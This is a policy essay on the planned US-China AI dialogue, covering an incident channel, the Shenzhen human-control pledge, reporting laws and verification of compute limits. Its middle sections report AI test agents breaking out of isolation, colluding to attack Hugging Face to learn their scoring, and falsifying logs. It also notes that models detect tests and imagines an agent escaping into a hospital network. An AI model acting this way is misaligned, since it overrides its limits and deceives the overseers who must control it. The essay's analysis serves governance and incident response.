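At the Washington summit, the United States and China agreed to the proposal. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents. It said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced much the same things but called them the "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel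 for "AI incidents". The different names are probably harmless as long as officials agree on which systems they mean.

The omissions from both texts matter more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports Kratsios's warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

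Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested a more detailed agenda for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The account said it had spoken to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. Under its agenda, the two governments would define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would also settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Finally, they would let more countries be heard. Bessent could accept most of this, but Kratsios would probably see including more countries as the drift he had warned about.

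On 8 October, reporters asked a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson when the dialogue would meet and at what level. The spokesperson told them to ask the responsible department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions. Trump went further, announcing "joint guardrails" and telling Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (The Epoch Times, 2026). Neither government has published these regulations, and it is hard to know which ones Trump had in mind, because he had just told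 the APEC summit that he opposed anything to control AI.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Around 21 November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th. Three days later a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin column still listed the next dialogue as due in November. No confirmation that the meeting happened seems to have appeared by early December. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced the first meeting of the Board of Trade's farm group the day after it ended. The officials may have met privately or postponed the meeting, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange.

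Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they are expected to deal with unresolved tariff issues. Publishing the incident channel's rules there, or at least the date of the next dialogue, would be modest progress.

Progress between the two militaries has also been uneven. At the Washington summit, the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and in Shanghai later that month. But an agreement on preventing accidents was still unfinished in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation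 of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Ships and aircraft are much easier to define than AI incidents, so the AI channel's rules could take even longer.

### The military pledge

In his CNBC interview, Bessent described the Shenzhen pledge in two ways: that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover a drone choosing its target, while the second might cover only the order that starts a campaign.

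VOA reports that the pledge to keep humans in charge of military AI did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the pledge would work or how it would be monitored.

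The United States might not have to change anything to keep such a promise. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean a person must approve each attack. Frudd reports that Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

China's armed forces want AI partly because it could help them decide faster than an enemy, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council. He told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendation. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target takes part in the decision but may not exercise much judgement.

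The statement from the A Coruña summit is more detailed, but neither the United States nor China signed it. Its 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Reuters reported at the time that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the principles, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea.

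The A Coruña text, like the Shenzhen pledge, isn't binding, so signing it doesn't prove that a country behaves any better. But a parliament or a journalist can read it and ask a defence minister whether the army has done the testing it calls for. Nobody can do that with the Shenzhen pledge, which is known only from one American official's account of a private meeting. The pledge's advantage is that it involves the two countries whose use of military AI worries other governments most.

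The Shenzhen pledge also covers more than the 2024 Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But neither government has published the pledge, whereas both published the Lima statement. The pledge would be worth considerably more if Beijing included Bessent's wording in its own account of a meeting.

### What an incident channel needs

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why a warning channel would be useful, and why it would be difficult to run. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

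METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test would score them. VOA, citing Reuters, adds that the agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

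The victim therefore knew about the attack before the company that caused it did. Even if the law had required OpenAI to warn the government within a day of finding out, the warning would have come about a week after the attack ended.

The channel will need domestic laws on reporting, because a government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it. In the United States, the closest equivalent is a California law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that Washington was moving slowly and his state could act first.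 But Trump's order against state AI laws could hinder that.

China sets a shorter reporting deadline for victims. Since November 2025, organisations that run computer networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. The rule is less clearly suited to a Chinese laboratory whose AI agent has broken into a network abroad.

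The two governments must also agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether it means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Paul Triolo suggested to VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. That would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but it could also produce many trivial reports. Kyle Chan's test of serious physical or economic harm would reduce the number of reports, but it would miss an agent that had entered a power company's network and not yet done any damage.

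A workable rule might require a warning whenever an AI agent enters a critical system in the other country, or whenever its developer cannot stop the agent. Both conditions depend on facts that engineers can establish, whereas the 2015 hacking agreement depended on intentions.

Someone has to receive the warning and understand it, and Triolo thinks technical staff in existing AI safety bodies or new regulators could do this. In the United States, CAISI is an obvious candidate, though it would need people on duty at night. Washington and Moscow solved a similar problem in 1988 by opening Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange standard messages about events such as missile launches. These routine messages give both staffs practice before a crisis.

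A direct channel works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo expects an AI channel to remain useful when relations are tense, but the balloon incident suggests that politicians may cut contact just when they need it. A channel run by engineers rather than ministers might last longer.

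The rules will also have to protect secrets. A useful warning reveals little about the model, but it has to include the internet addresses the agent used, the accounts it took over and the software it left behind. A full account of a break-in reveals the weak points in the victim's network. Triolo says whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect such information.

Finally, both sides need to know what happens after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not cover this or who would staff the channel. The receiver should at least acknowledge the warning, and the sender should provide an update by a fixed time. Yuyuan Tantian's idea of consequences for failing to report is reasonable, but penalties should apply only to hiding an accident, because a government that expects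 punishment for each accident it admits will admit fewer of them.

### A break-in at a Chinese hospital

An AI agent could escape during testing at an American company, break into the network of a hospital in Chengdu and lock its patient records. Something similar has already happened to an American ally on a smaller scale. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

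Beijing would probably learn of the Chengdu attack before Washington did. The hospital has to report to the Chinese authorities within hours, and their investigators might soon trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States. An accident would then look almost the same as an American cyberattack. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

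With a working channel, the whole response might take a day. A Chinese duty officer sends the server addresses and asks whether anyone in America recognises them. The American officer contacts the firm that rents out the servers, and the firm identifies the customer. The AI company then shuts down the agent, preserves its records and checks whether the agent has copied itself anywhere else. Washington tells Beijing which accounts and tools the agent used, so other hospitals can look for them.

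Without a US reporting law, the American officer would have to call companies and hope they cooperate. OpenAI took about a week to identify its own agents in July, even though it had good reason to hurry. During a similar delay, the hospital could be treating patients without their records, and officials in Beijing could come under pressure to retaliate.

Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Logs would help less than usual, because agents sometimes falsify them and the company could have edited them. An investigation by outsiders such as METR would be more convincing, especially if the company published it. Beijing would also have more reason to believe Washington about a big accident if Washington had already used the channel to report several small ones that Beijing could confirm.

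Some cases are too dangerous to leave to duty officers. Melanie Sisson told VOA that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, or infrastructure of similar importance, both countries' leaders should hear about it quickly. The rules should list these systems, because an engineer who spots the problem at night may be afraid to wake a president.

### Checking larger promises

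Verification matters much more for promises to restrict AI development than for warnings, because a false warning would waste some of the receiver's time, while a country whose rival secretly broke a limit could lose the race. Verification is easiest where AI leaves physical traces. An Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, which exceeds the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Satellites can see the buildings and cooling equipment, and the power lines are hard to hide. But a site with 750 chips needs only about one megawatt and could fit inside an ordinary warehouse.

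The table sets out the main methods.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | Large data centres and roughly how much power they use | Small sites and what the computers are doing | Usable now |
| Chip sales and factory records | Roughly how many advanced chips a country has | Smuggled chips and undeclared production | Usable now, with gaps |
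| Location checks on chips | Whether a chip is still where its buyer said it would be | Chips without the feature | In early use |
| Training records made by chips | Whether a declared training run stayed within a limit | Training on hidden chips | At the research stage |
| Data centre inspections | The number and type of chips on site | Other sites and work done between visits | Familiar from arms control, untried between AI rivals |
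| Evaluators inside companies | How a company trains and tests its models | Secret projects elsewhere | Proposed for American companies, with no Chinese equivalent |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and deliberate cheating | Anything staff are afraid to reveal | Possible in the US, very risky in China |

To check how much computing power a developer used to train a model, inspectors would have to combine several of these methods. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system with three parts:

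1. During training, each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that would change if the weights were different.
2. The developer later gives inspectors a record of how it trained the model. They repeat small parts of the training and check that the results match the stored fingerprints.
3. Inspectors track chips from the factory onwards, so that the developer cannot secretly train a model on chips they don't know about.

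Nobody has used the complete system. To repeat parts of the training, inspectors would also need access to the developer's model and data on a secure computer that both governments trusted not to leak them. Tracking the chips is probably the hardest part, since China already has large numbers of them and Huawei makes more.

The United States is developing one of these tools, chip tracking, to help enforce export controls rather than verify a treaty. Congress plans to include measures to track licensed chips in the annual defence bill, according to the Ukrainian site UA.News, which summarises a *South China Morning Post* report. Beijing is unlikely to welcome these measures as neutral verification. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible tracking and remote shut-off functions in its H20 chips. A system for verifying a treaty would probably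 need Chinese engineers to help design it and would have to cover Huawei's chips as well.

Inspections between rival powers have some record of success. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked what left the gates and didn't need to see everything inside. Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips that arrive without reading the centre's files. But a model's weights would be harder to monitor than missiles, which are too big to slip past a guard, because an engineer could carry the weights out on a portable drive or send them over a network.

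Even good inspectors would have trouble checking several kinds of promise. A ban on using AI to improve AI would be difficult to check because the experiments can run on the same chips that serve ordinary customers. A company could also distil a stronger model without the enormous data centre that satellites can spot. Promises about a model's behaviour are also hard to check because models can detect tests.

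Bessent's military pledge may be the hardest to verify. A drone that needs permission to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other within minutes. The two governments could show each other their rules and training exercises, but neither could be sure what the other's weapons would do in a war.

A limit on the largest training runs is easier to verify, because cheating would require a great many chips. Verification only has to catch violations big enough to matter, early enough for the other country to respond. If the American lead is four to nine months, inspectors would have to find a large secret project within a few months. AI Frontiers' claim that auditors with wide access could verify a slowdown today is plausible for sites that companies have declared, but much less convincing for sites they have hidden.

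The two governments are discussing far less than a slowdown would require. They could set up a basic incident channel within months if they agreed on its rules. Trustworthy checks on chips would probably take years to develop, and engineers would need to start well before politicians wanted a treaty. Neither government's published account of the dialogue mentions work on such checks.

### What two governments can settle alone

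The United States and China could do a lot without anyone else. Together they have about 90% of the supercomputing power that the UN panel counted, so a limit they both kept would at first cover most frontier development. They can also:

- warn each other about accidents involving their own companies' models
- publish rules on which military decisions must stay with humans
- tell each other what they require of developers before a model's release, which Abiri's column proposes as the next subject for the dialogue
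- let each other's inspectors into data centres on their own territory

Direct talks suit these tasks better than a meeting of 193 countries. Only the United States can compel an American company to explain an attack on a Chinese hospital, and a Chinese official may speak more frankly about a failure if fewer governments are listening.

Shared tests are harder for two governments to produce alone. China is outside the safety institutes' network, so American and Chinese officials would have to repeat the network's work on measurement or find a way to use it together. A third party could also help when they disagreed. If CAISI called a Chinese model dangerous and Beijing called the test biased, a test result from Singapore might persuade both governments.

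Other countries also need access to evidence. The Australian government had a direct interest in OpenAI's agents after one of them entered its health statistics service, but it is not part of a dialogue between Washington and Beijing. The US and Chinese governments might both prefer to keep an embarrassing accident quiet, and a private channel would let them. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel cannot force either country to disclose anything, but they can give published evidence to governments that have no frontier laboratory.

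Verification would soon involve other countries. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which use Dutch machines, and many of the memory chips that go with them come from South Korea. Counting chips would require records from companies in these countries. Inspections in China would also miss the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Developers in other countries could also undermine a bilateral limit. France has Mistral, and the United Arab Emirates has money, energy and American chips. Both countries are well behind today, but if the US and China slowed down, a company could move its work to a country that hadn't agreed to the limit, or build on a powerful open model already released.

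An agreement between a few countries can attract many others but still fail to stop those that refuse to join, as happened with the 1963 test ban treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it, then opened it to all countries, and more than 100 signed within months. France and China refused. France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.
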